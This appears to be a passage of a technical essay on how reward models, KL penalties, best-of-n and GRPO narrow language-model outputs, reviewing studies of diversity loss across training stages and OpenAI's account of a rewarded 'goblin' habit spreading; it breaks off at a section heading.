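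Adding the usual penalty makes the outcome depend on the reference model. At β = 1, the policy's odds of writing A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer A. The policy therefore matches people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model writes both types equally often, unless two distortions happen to cancel out. Suppose the reference model writes A 99 times as often as B, and 60% of people prefer B. After training at β = 1, the odds of A are 99 × 40/60, or 66 to 1, so the policy writes A 98.5% of the time even though most people prefer B. In this case, lowering β would make B more common until the policy matched the 60/40 split in people's preferences, and lowering it further would make A almost disappear.

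Xiao and colleagues also looked for such extreme reference odds in real models. They had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B write two responses to each of many prompts, and compared the probabilities of the two. One response often had close to 100% of the pair's total probability. The reward models' preferences for the same pairs were much more even.

This result is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If each token has a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens is about a million times as probable as one of 120. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain their result. A large difference between two exact wordings is also little evidence of a difference between two types of response, because each type includes very many wordings. The reference model wrote both responses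 in every pair, so it could produce either one.

### A probability above zero can still be negligible

However, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents the policy from collapsing to a single response or a small set of them. It proves that the optimal policy gives every response a probability above zero, as long as the reference model does.

The proof is correct, since an exponential is never zero. But the part of the conclusion about a small set doesn't follow, because a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. In the 60:40 case, B's probability is about 1 in 3,300 at β = 0.05, so a user who asked a thousand times would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing B at all. At β = 0.01, the probability is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷, so a system that wrote a billion responses a second would take about 13 years, on average, to produce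 B once.

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining variety more strictly. They require every high-reward response to have a high probability, and 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ is far too low.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no β and uses only the order of the scores. Suppose again that the language model writes A and B equally often and every A outscores every B. The system returns a B only if all n responses are B's, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is 25% when n = 2, 6.25% when n = 4 and about 0.0015% when n = 16.

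Real responses of the same type vary in score. Some weaver metaphors are better than others, and a good one can outscore a mediocre river metaphor. Suppose the scores within each type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average A scores 0.41 higher than the average B. The chance that the system returns a B is then about 40% when n = 4 and 33% when n = 16. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the two types' scores hardly overlap, and the chance at n = 4 is close to 6.25% again. The effect of best-of-n therefore depends on how large the gap is relative to the variation within each type.

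A developer may also train the language model to imitate the winning responses and then repeat the process. If every A outscores every B and n = 4, a B wins only when all four responses are B's. B's share therefore falls from 50% to 6.25% in the first round and to about 0.0015% in the second.

### Algorithms that rescale the scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that can also ignore the size of a gap. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

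advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a group contains four A's that score 1 and four B's that score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each A gets an advantage of +1 and each B gets −1. If the A's score only 0.01, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.005, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. The advantages are zero only if the A's and B's score exactly the same.

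In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. In large groups, it keeps the average direction of the update the same but divides its size by the standard deviation, according to an analysis in *SocialRL* (2026). Prompts whose responses score almost the same therefore get larger steps for a given gap. The penalty isn't rescaled with the scores, so it becomes relatively weaker on those prompts.

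The strength of this effect can be calculated for groups of eight if all A's share one score and all B's share another. When the two types are equally common, the rescaled update changes the odds as strongly as a raw gap of about 1.86 would. As B becomes rare, the equivalent gap rises to √7, or about 2.65. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these gaps correspond to preferences of 86:14 and 93:7. The size of the true gap doesn't affect the result, so the policy would end up the same if people preferred A by 50.1 to 49.9. At β = 0.1, the push toward A and the penalty would balance only when A was hundreds of billions of times as likely as B.

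Variation within each type also weakens this effect. If the scores of each type have a standard deviation of 1, an average lead of 0.41 gives the A's an average advantage of 0.20, and a lead of 0.01 gives them only 0.005. The division enlarges small gaps most when all the responses in a group score about the same. Equally good responses are likely to score that way, unless the reward model spreads their scores out at random. In that case, the random differences determine which responses training favours.

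The limited evidence from open-ended tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on chat prompts with scores from a reward model. They left the division out of their own method because it amplifies noise in rewards that can take any value, and they report that this improved both quality and diversity. Standard GRPO, which includes the division, reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08 in their smaller model. The division can't explain all of that drop, since the score gaps themselves also favour some answers.

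Several newer algorithms leave out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two of its variants and attributes the difference in what they optimise to how each treats the standard deviation. But the division is useful for putting different rewards on a common scale. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The share of outputs with the right format was 76% with the division and zero without it.

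### What training actually reaches

The formula for π* describes the best possible policy, and a training run can miss it in either direction. Dymetman distinguishes two reasons. The network may be unable to represent π* (the misspecification gap), or training may fail to find the best policy the network can represent (the optimization gap).

Training often ends well before the policy reaches the optimum. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's average score would be 10 standard deviations above the reference model's. The reference model would almost never write a response that good, if one exists at all, so early training has no such examples to learn from.

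The size of the gap also affects how fast a policy changes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training without a penalty, in which a simple policy chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. They prove that the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes at a rate of

p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its score minus the policy's average score. If A and B are the only outcomes, and p is the probability of A, this works out as 2p(1 − p) times the score gap. A policy with a gap of 0.01 therefore takes about 40 times as long to reach a given imbalance as one with a gap of 0.41. Without a penalty, both would eventually write only A, but a short training run could leave the first almost unchanged.

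GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on realistic chat prompts with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and found no collapse. They tested both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The average score rose from 10.9 to 14.8 with GRPO and 15.6 with RLOO. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about an eighth, while a measure of variety in wording rose. Dividing by the standard deviation made little visible difference. The experiment shows that a policy can gain a lot of reward while staying far from the extreme optimum that a small β implies, but one small model isn't enough to show that collapse is unusual.

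Training can also make a model's outputs less varied than the formula predicts. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up giving the same answer every time, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start.

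*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* presents this result as support for its theory, but the result only partly fits. With equal rewards, the optimal policy should keep the original odds between 1 and 2, so it should not remove the less likely answer completely unless that answer was already very rare. The optimal policy also doesn't explain why some runs settled on 2, the less likely answer. The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, attributes the collapse to the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimises it. The formula supports that claim when the scores are unequal and β is small. When the scores are equal, something in the training process must be adding to the imbalance.

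Sinha and colleagues' equation suggests that if A and B have equal scores and a worse outcome also exists, the more common one gains faster, because both have the same positive advantage but the more common one has a higher p. In the earlier example of 40% rivers, 10% weavers and 50% poor responses, suppose both metaphors score 1 and anything poor scores 0. Rivers start out four times as common as weavers. According to the equation, they are almost 10 times as common once poor responses fall to 10%, and about 30 times once those fall to 1%. The penalised optimum would have kept the ratio at four to one.

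The equation doesn't prove the researchers' claim that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. If every outcome has the same score, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change on average. The result also depends on how training updates the policy. An update that changed the logarithm of each outcome's probability in proportion to its advantage would keep rivers four times as common as weavers. If the objective includes a penalty on divergence from the reference model, its optimum is again π*, which preserves the original odds between outcomes with equal scores.

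The effect can still be strong in practice. Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. A policy that took all 42 paths equally often would reach the first goal 83% of the time. A policy trained using GRPO with a bonus for randomness found both goals early in training, but by the end it reached the first nearly 100% of the time.

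Dymetman shows that a network's limits can have the same result. His toy model writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last digits match. Nine sequences qualify. The policy chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it can't directly match the last digit to the first, but it can still earn the reward by repeating the same digit. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output is 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% is just 000. The six valid sequences with a different middle digit, such as 010, make up about 49% of the reference model's valid output, but the trained policy rarely produces them. A version with access to both earlier digits could represent the optimal policy exactly, but it also collapsed when β was small enough.

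Repeated training can also move a policy further. Some developers stop partway, make the trained policy the new reference model and continue from there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. With the 60:40 preference and β = 1, A's share would be 60% after one round, 69% after two, 88% after five and 98.3% after ten. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference model and lowering β led to about the same reward model scores, but resetting produced better responses by the study's measure of true quality.

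In their paper's largest language-model test, Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions. They rewarded every valid solution equally and penalised divergence from the original model. With GRPO, the trained model found 16% of the valid solutions to puzzles about cause and effect, 32% for three-dimensional structures and 9.5% for logical expressions. A model trained with a version of GRPO that divides each reward by how often its solution appears found 44%, 90% and 61%. These results show that the training algorithm can make a big difference to variety even when the rewards are equal. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed. The rewards came from an exact check of each solution, and none of the paper's experiments used a reward model trained on people's preferences.

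## How much of the sameness of trained models comes from reward models?

Chat models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Reward models could be the reason, since training can make a model give one response almost every time even if it scores only slightly higher than the others. But a language model may also have tended to give the same answers before reward training, or learned them from examples that other language models wrote. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one of them.

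### How similar the responses are

Alongside their rating study, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the outputs of more than 70 language models vary, and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, 50 times per request, at settings that allow high randomness. The researchers converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the 50 responses a model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, the figure was still 61%.

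Different models also gave similar responses, with the average similarity between two models ranging from 71% to 82%. Some responses shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Different models' metaphors about time also fell into the same river and weaver clusters.

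It is hard to say how high a similarity of 0.8 is. Random pairs of responses from the whole study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, and any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a motto. People's answers to the same requests would be a better comparison. Similarity also doesn't directly measure whether responses share an idea. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that one model's river metaphors had an average similarity of only 0.69 to each other, while its metaphors comparing nostalgia to a time machine averaged 0.91. The clusters and identical sentences are easier to interpret.

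Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, training on preferences, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes of this sameness. They suggest that different models may resemble one another because their developers use similar data or text generated by the same models. They can't determine the cause from their measurements, because they compared finished models and many developers don't disclose how they trained theirs.

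### One model, stage by stage

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training. The first stage after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often comes next. It has the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. If learned preferences were the main cause of sameness, most of the sameness should appear during DPO.

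Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced it, both among responses to the same prompt and across prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that later studies attributed the loss to DPO in stories, the reward step in creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning.

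Fortier and colleagues repeated Jiang and colleagues' measurement on two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models. After SFT alone, the responses to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests had the most similar responses after every stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Preference training seems to have strengthened a pattern already present after SFT.

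Fortier and colleagues left the base model, which has only been through pretraining, out of this comparison because it doesn't reliably answer requests. Karouzos and colleagues included it when they had versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

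| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

DPO accounts for about a third of the diversity that Instruct lost, but only about 6% of what Think lost before its small recovery. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT stage that came before DPO. Two models had written all of Think's SFT examples, and after imitating them Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. However, the two versions aren't independent, because Instruct started from Think's SFT version and regained some variety when its developers trained it on broader data.

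Losing some variety is an improvement, because a base model's varied outputs include many bad ones. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. The loss among correct answers was less than 10% of the total on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories can't be checked for correctness in this way. By the study's measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the trained models. But a language model acting as judge rated the trained models' stories better in more than 97% of comparisons, so some of the lost variety may have been stories that nobody would want.

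Sameness also varies widely between models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by meaning. All ten fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for Qwen3-14B-Instruct, 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The rate was also 1.0% for the Qwen base model, although its answers fell into more groups on average than those of any trained model. The paper concludes that training after pretraining causes the sameness. But it compares the Llama and Mistral models with Qwen's base model instead of their own, and Qwen has not released an SFT-only version that would show which stage was responsible.

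Another limitation of the Tülu and Olmo results is that neither family's training, as these studies describe it, includes reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. The DPO figures show the effect of training on preferences, but maximising a reward model's score could narrow the outputs more or less than DPO did.

### Preferences that pretraining leaves behind

If sameness is already strong after SFT, the example answers could have caused it, or they could have exposed preferences from pretraining. Fortier and colleagues tested this by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test or used an image they expected to dominate. The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Time, nostalgia, doubt and language each had one image that was clearly the most common, while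 the images for hope were more varied.

Fortier and colleagues then added a single example metaphor for each topic. When the example used the image that was already the most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share was only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as one comparing time to a sandwich, had no effect, and 48% of the metaphors about time still used a river. They conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it.

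Their follow-up limits that conclusion. Repeating the unlikely metaphor about time five to seven times was enough for the model to learn it, and seven examples are less than 1% of this training set. A commercial dataset with millions of examples could easily repeat a favourite image more than seven times. The experiment also involved a reward model, because the researchers made 15 passes through the data and kept the version whose responses Tülu 3's reward model scored highest.

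Base models with no further training provide stronger evidence for the role of pretraining. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama's base model the text "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is", it continued with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. They then added "Sure! Happy to help." before the text, as a chat assistant might. With this opening, 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. A base model can therefore produce one image most of the time without any training on preference pairs, although its pretraining text may include some output from earlier chat assistants.

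Later training may change which image a model uses most often. The thief dominated in two of these three base models, but it isn't one of the two visible clusters in Jiang and colleagues' study of chat models. This is weak evidence, because the models and prompts differ. Even if later training did cause the change, the reward model may not be responsible, because SFT can also change the most common image. For example, Llama's base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, while the version fine-tuned on the food metaphors most often compared it to a photograph.

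### Changing only the reward model

The most direct test is to train the same policy with two reward models that differ in a single preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) did this for formatting. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to label them, and trained the policy on the labels with DPO. They repeated this with reward models trained on extra data favouring lists, bold type or both. The extra data for each feature was at most 1.4% of the original dataset.

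The policy trained with the bold-favouring reward model used more bold type than the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and the policy trained with the reward model that favoured both features used more of both. Only the reward model differed, so its preferences must have caused the difference. The ordinary reward model also increased the policy's use of these formats, even though the starting model already favoured them.

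*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) suppressed a reward model's unwanted preferences while it scored responses. With the unmodified reward model, DPO made Gemma 2 and Llama 3 write longer responses with more bold type and more paragraphs. With the modified one, the number of paragraphs in the published examples rose only from five to six for Gemma 2 and stayed the same for Llama 3. A few examples can't show the size of the effect, but they suggest that the reward model's preferences caused some of these changes.

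Both experiments concern layout, but most complaints about sameness are about ideas. Someone could use the same design to test ideas by training a policy with two reward models that differ only in how they score river metaphors.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to prefer one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. When tested on new questions, the models increasingly chose the trained side by default, even on topics missing from the training data and in free-form answers. They also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to, so this kind of sameness can persist even when a user asks for something different.

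In the RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model made it harder to steer the model towards the other side. This fits the formula for the optimal policy. But every training label in the standard runs favoured the same side, so these results don't show what a 60:40 preference would do. SFT on the same one-sided answers also had this effect, and models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. One-sided rewards and one-sided examples can therefore both narrow a model's answers.

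### Overused words

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "underscore", far more than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback could be responsible. They gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first half of each of 9,853 scientific abstracts to complete. The Instruct version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, though the base version had used it only once or twice in total. Of the 814 words that the Instruct version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more common in its output than in the original human text.

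This comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, because the Instruct version had been through both. Juzek and Ward argue that SFT isn't known to cause overuse, but Fortier and colleagues' results make it a more plausible cause than Juzek and Ward assume.

They therefore also tested whether people like these words. They had the Instruct version write many variants of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs in which one variant contained more of the overused words. To resemble the people who often rate text for AI companies, they recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the variant with more of the overused words.

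A preference that small could still matter, because training with a small β amplifies slight score gaps. But the preference may not exist. Juzek and Ward's main test treats every rating as independent. Their regression accounts for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives an estimate of 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error. They report the estimate as highly significant, but that test compares it with zero rather than 50%.

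"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, but when the variant with more overused words contained it, participants preferred that variant only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward saw a similar dislike of "delve" in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). People may now associate these words with AI, in which case today's raters would react differently from the people whose labels trained the model. The newer study makes human feedback a plausible cause of overused words, but Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the ratings or test how a reward model scores the words.

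### The goblins in ChatGPT

In a better-documented case, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward.

OpenAI first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

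The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the reason was that the setting instructed the model to use playful language.

Staff then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between prompts, but the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The reward could have favoured playfulness in general, with goblins as a side effect.

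OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with or without that prompt. The company concludes that the habit spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself when outputs that mention creatures become examples for later SFT. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

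OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

This is strong evidence that a reward can spread a stylistic habit well beyond its intended setting. However, OpenAI doesn't report a controlled experiment that trained the same model with and without the reward. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 after March because people could no longer select the Nerdy personality, so the drop doesn't test whether the reward caused the habit. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons or from another kind of grader.

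### Separating the causes

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it could show that a reward or preference caused sameness.

| Evidence | What differed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| *From Lists to Emojis* | The reward model's preference for lists and bold type | Whether ideas behave like formatting |
| *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* | Whether the reward model's biases were suppressed | The average size of the effect |
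| Dierking and colleagues | The favoured side, the training method and the penalty | The effect of slight preferences |
| OpenAI | Rewards for outputs with and without creatures | Whether another change contributed |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Fortier and colleagues | The stage of training | Whether a stage's method or its data is responsible |
| Juzek and Ward | Base and Instruct versions, plus ratings of word choice | Whether SFT caused the overuse |
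| Jiang and colleagues | Finished models | Any of the causes |

Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety without a reward model. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) rewarded language models only for correct final answers. Their answers became less varied, even on questions they hadn't solved, and they eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of attempts. But when developers applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to Olmo 3's base model, skipping SFT and DPO, the model kept 93% of its diversity on average. Its stories, which the training didn't reward, stayed about as varied as before, and the judge found them no better.

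None of this fully explains why models from different companies resemble one another. Separate reward models could push their policies towards different favourites, unless their developers used similar preference data. Shared pretraining text is a plausible cause, but *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) offers some evidence that it isn't the only one. Among 15 outcomes, the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, which share a base model, had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama's correlations with DeepSeek, GLM and GPT models, none of which share its base, were between 0.57 and 0.60. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, so noise may account for much of its low correlation with Llama. Preferences among outcomes also may not predict which metaphors a model writes.

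Text generated by other models could explain the resemblance, and it also complicates the stage-by-stage results. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 generated some of the SFT examples for Olmo 3's Instruct version, and OpenAI had trained those models on human preferences. If training with a reward model had made GPT-4 favour a certain image, Olmo could learn to favour it by imitation, and a comparison of stages would count the resulting sameness as an effect of SFT. DPO's share of the loss of diversity could therefore understate the influence of reward models.

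## When is it a mistake to pick a winner?

Giving everyone the same kind of answer is sometimes reasonable. If someone asks for one metaphor and most people prefer rivers, a river is the best guess. Picking a winner becomes a mistake when the assistant knows more about the user, when the user sees more than one answer, or when the feature that made a response win has no value to anyone.

### One answer for an unknown user

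Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.8, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0.8. The table shows the average value under four policies.

| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always give A | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 |
| Always give B | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88 |
| Give A 60% of the time, at random | 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.904 |
| Give each user their favourite | 1 |

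Random mixing does worse than always giving A, because each B goes to an unknown user who would probably have preferred A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, the model that maximises total welfare always gives the response with the higher average utility.

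A coin flip between the two answers would yield a welfare of 0.90 here. Compared with that, always giving A gains 0.02, the 60:40 mix gains 0.004, and matching answers to users gains 0.10. Learning what the user wants therefore raises welfare five times as much as always picking the winner, A.

The calculation assumes that both groups care equally. If the 40% valued A at only 0.5, A would still win the vote, but B would have the higher average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show how much average value can be lost this way. They put each user's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that users choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap of k times the difference in value. If each user provides one comparison and k = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average value. This is the worst case over all possible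 populations, so typical losses may be much smaller.

Some single requests call for a mix of responses. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight kinds by what variation would mean to a user. One kind is random generation, such as rolling an imaginary die. A model that always rolls a four has failed, even though four is a valid roll. They want no variation for a question with one correct answer, and only the method to vary for a maths problem.

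### Where the loss arises

Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times for one online shop that sells leather wallets, and it answered "Amazon" each time. The same answer may suit four separate customers, but a customer who asks again hoping for an alternative learns nothing from the repeats.

In the example with A and B, a user who sees both answers and picks a favourite gets a value of 1, while one who sees A twice gets 0.92 on average. Even blind mixing now helps. If the assistant draws two answers independently, each with a 60% chance of being A, the user sees both kinds 48% of the time and the average value is 0.952. For two draws, the best mix is exactly the population's own split. If a share m of users prefers A and the assistant gives A with probability q, the expected loss is proportional to

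(1 − m)·q² + m·(1 − q)²,

which is smallest when q = m. With four draws, the best mix moves closer to even, at about 53:47. An assistant that deliberately offers one of each does better still.

It isn't always clear what counts as a different answer. Jain and colleagues asked annotators whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully. Their labels matched 74% of the time on creative writing, compared with 85 to 99% on the other kinds of task.

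Repetition can also hurt people who each see only one answer. Suppose the best slogan for a car-cleaning business is worth 1 if no local rival uses it and 0.5 if one does, while the second-best is worth 0.95 if no rival uses it. Two rivals who both receive the best slogan get 0.5 each. If they receive different slogans, one gets 1 and the other 0.95. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't measure this loss, and neither can an annotator who compares two slogans without knowing who else will use them.

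The harm from picking a winner also depends on whether the same people lose each time. If a different 40% of users prefer B on each request, everyone averages about 0.92 over many requests. If the same 40% prefer B every time, they stay at 0.8 while everyone else gets 1. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model can produce this outcome by following the majority group and ignoring the minority. An even mix of A and B would give both groups 0.9, but it would lower the overall average from 0.92 to 0.9.

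Whether equality is worth that cost is a moral question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, relates it to the older dispute between maximising average welfare and protecting minorities from harm. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of welfare measures that covers both positions:

welfare = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

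Here u is the value each person receives. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, and as α grows it gives more weight to the worst off. In the example, always giving A is the best policy until α reaches about 1.8. Above that, some mixing is better, and the best mix approaches an even split as α keeps growing. Someone can therefore care moderately about inequality and still favour a single winner, at least when the losing group loses only 0.2.

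There is no such trade-off when a reward model gives higher scores for something nobody wants. The Skywork model, for example, raises a text's score for triple spaces by as much as a 60:40 preference between metaphors would. A weaver metaphor with triple spaces would tie with a normally spaced river metaphor that 60% of readers preferred. If the spacing effect were slightly larger, the weaver metaphor would win despite being less popular and uglier.

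### Does training need a winner?

Reinforcement learning needs differences between scores. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, a policy learns nothing from a GRPO group whose rewards are all equal. This seems to be a reason to give responses different scores, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantify the argument in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores among responses the policy writes to a prompt. Other things equal, the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

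They also trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models, and used a separate reward model to stand in for true quality. One of the reward models used for training ranked every pair correctly but gave responses similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training with it improved Pythia's responses more slowly, by the stand-in measure, than training with less accurate reward models, whose variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

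However, Razin and colleagues built the slow reward model by shrinking the gaps between responses in general, including those between good and bad ones. Giving equally good responses equal scores would remove much less variance. Suppose half of a policy's responses are poor and score 0. The other half are good, split evenly between rivers that score 2.5 and weavers that score 1.5. The variance is 1.125. If all the good responses scored 2 instead, the variance would be 1, and the minimum training time would rise by only 4%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also argues for higher reward variance, and describes the benefit as separating strong responses from mediocre ones.

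More variance doesn't guarantee more progress. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and its own scores rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise more than with the other models. The argument for variance doesn't apply to best-of-n, where they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the gaps between its scores.

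Late in training, when most responses are already good and their scores are close, the remaining differences may be mostly taste or noise. This weakens the argument for artificial gaps at the stage where it might seem strongest. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) both show that identically configured reward models disagree. GRPO can magnify such noise when it divides by the standard deviation, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves for prompts with little reward variance.

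*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a worst case from recommendation, where an item's reward is the share of 40 people who named it. An item that only one person named can receive the same advantage as one that all 40 named if it is its group's only successful recommendation. One of the paper's models trained well despite the division.

### Is a narrower model safer?

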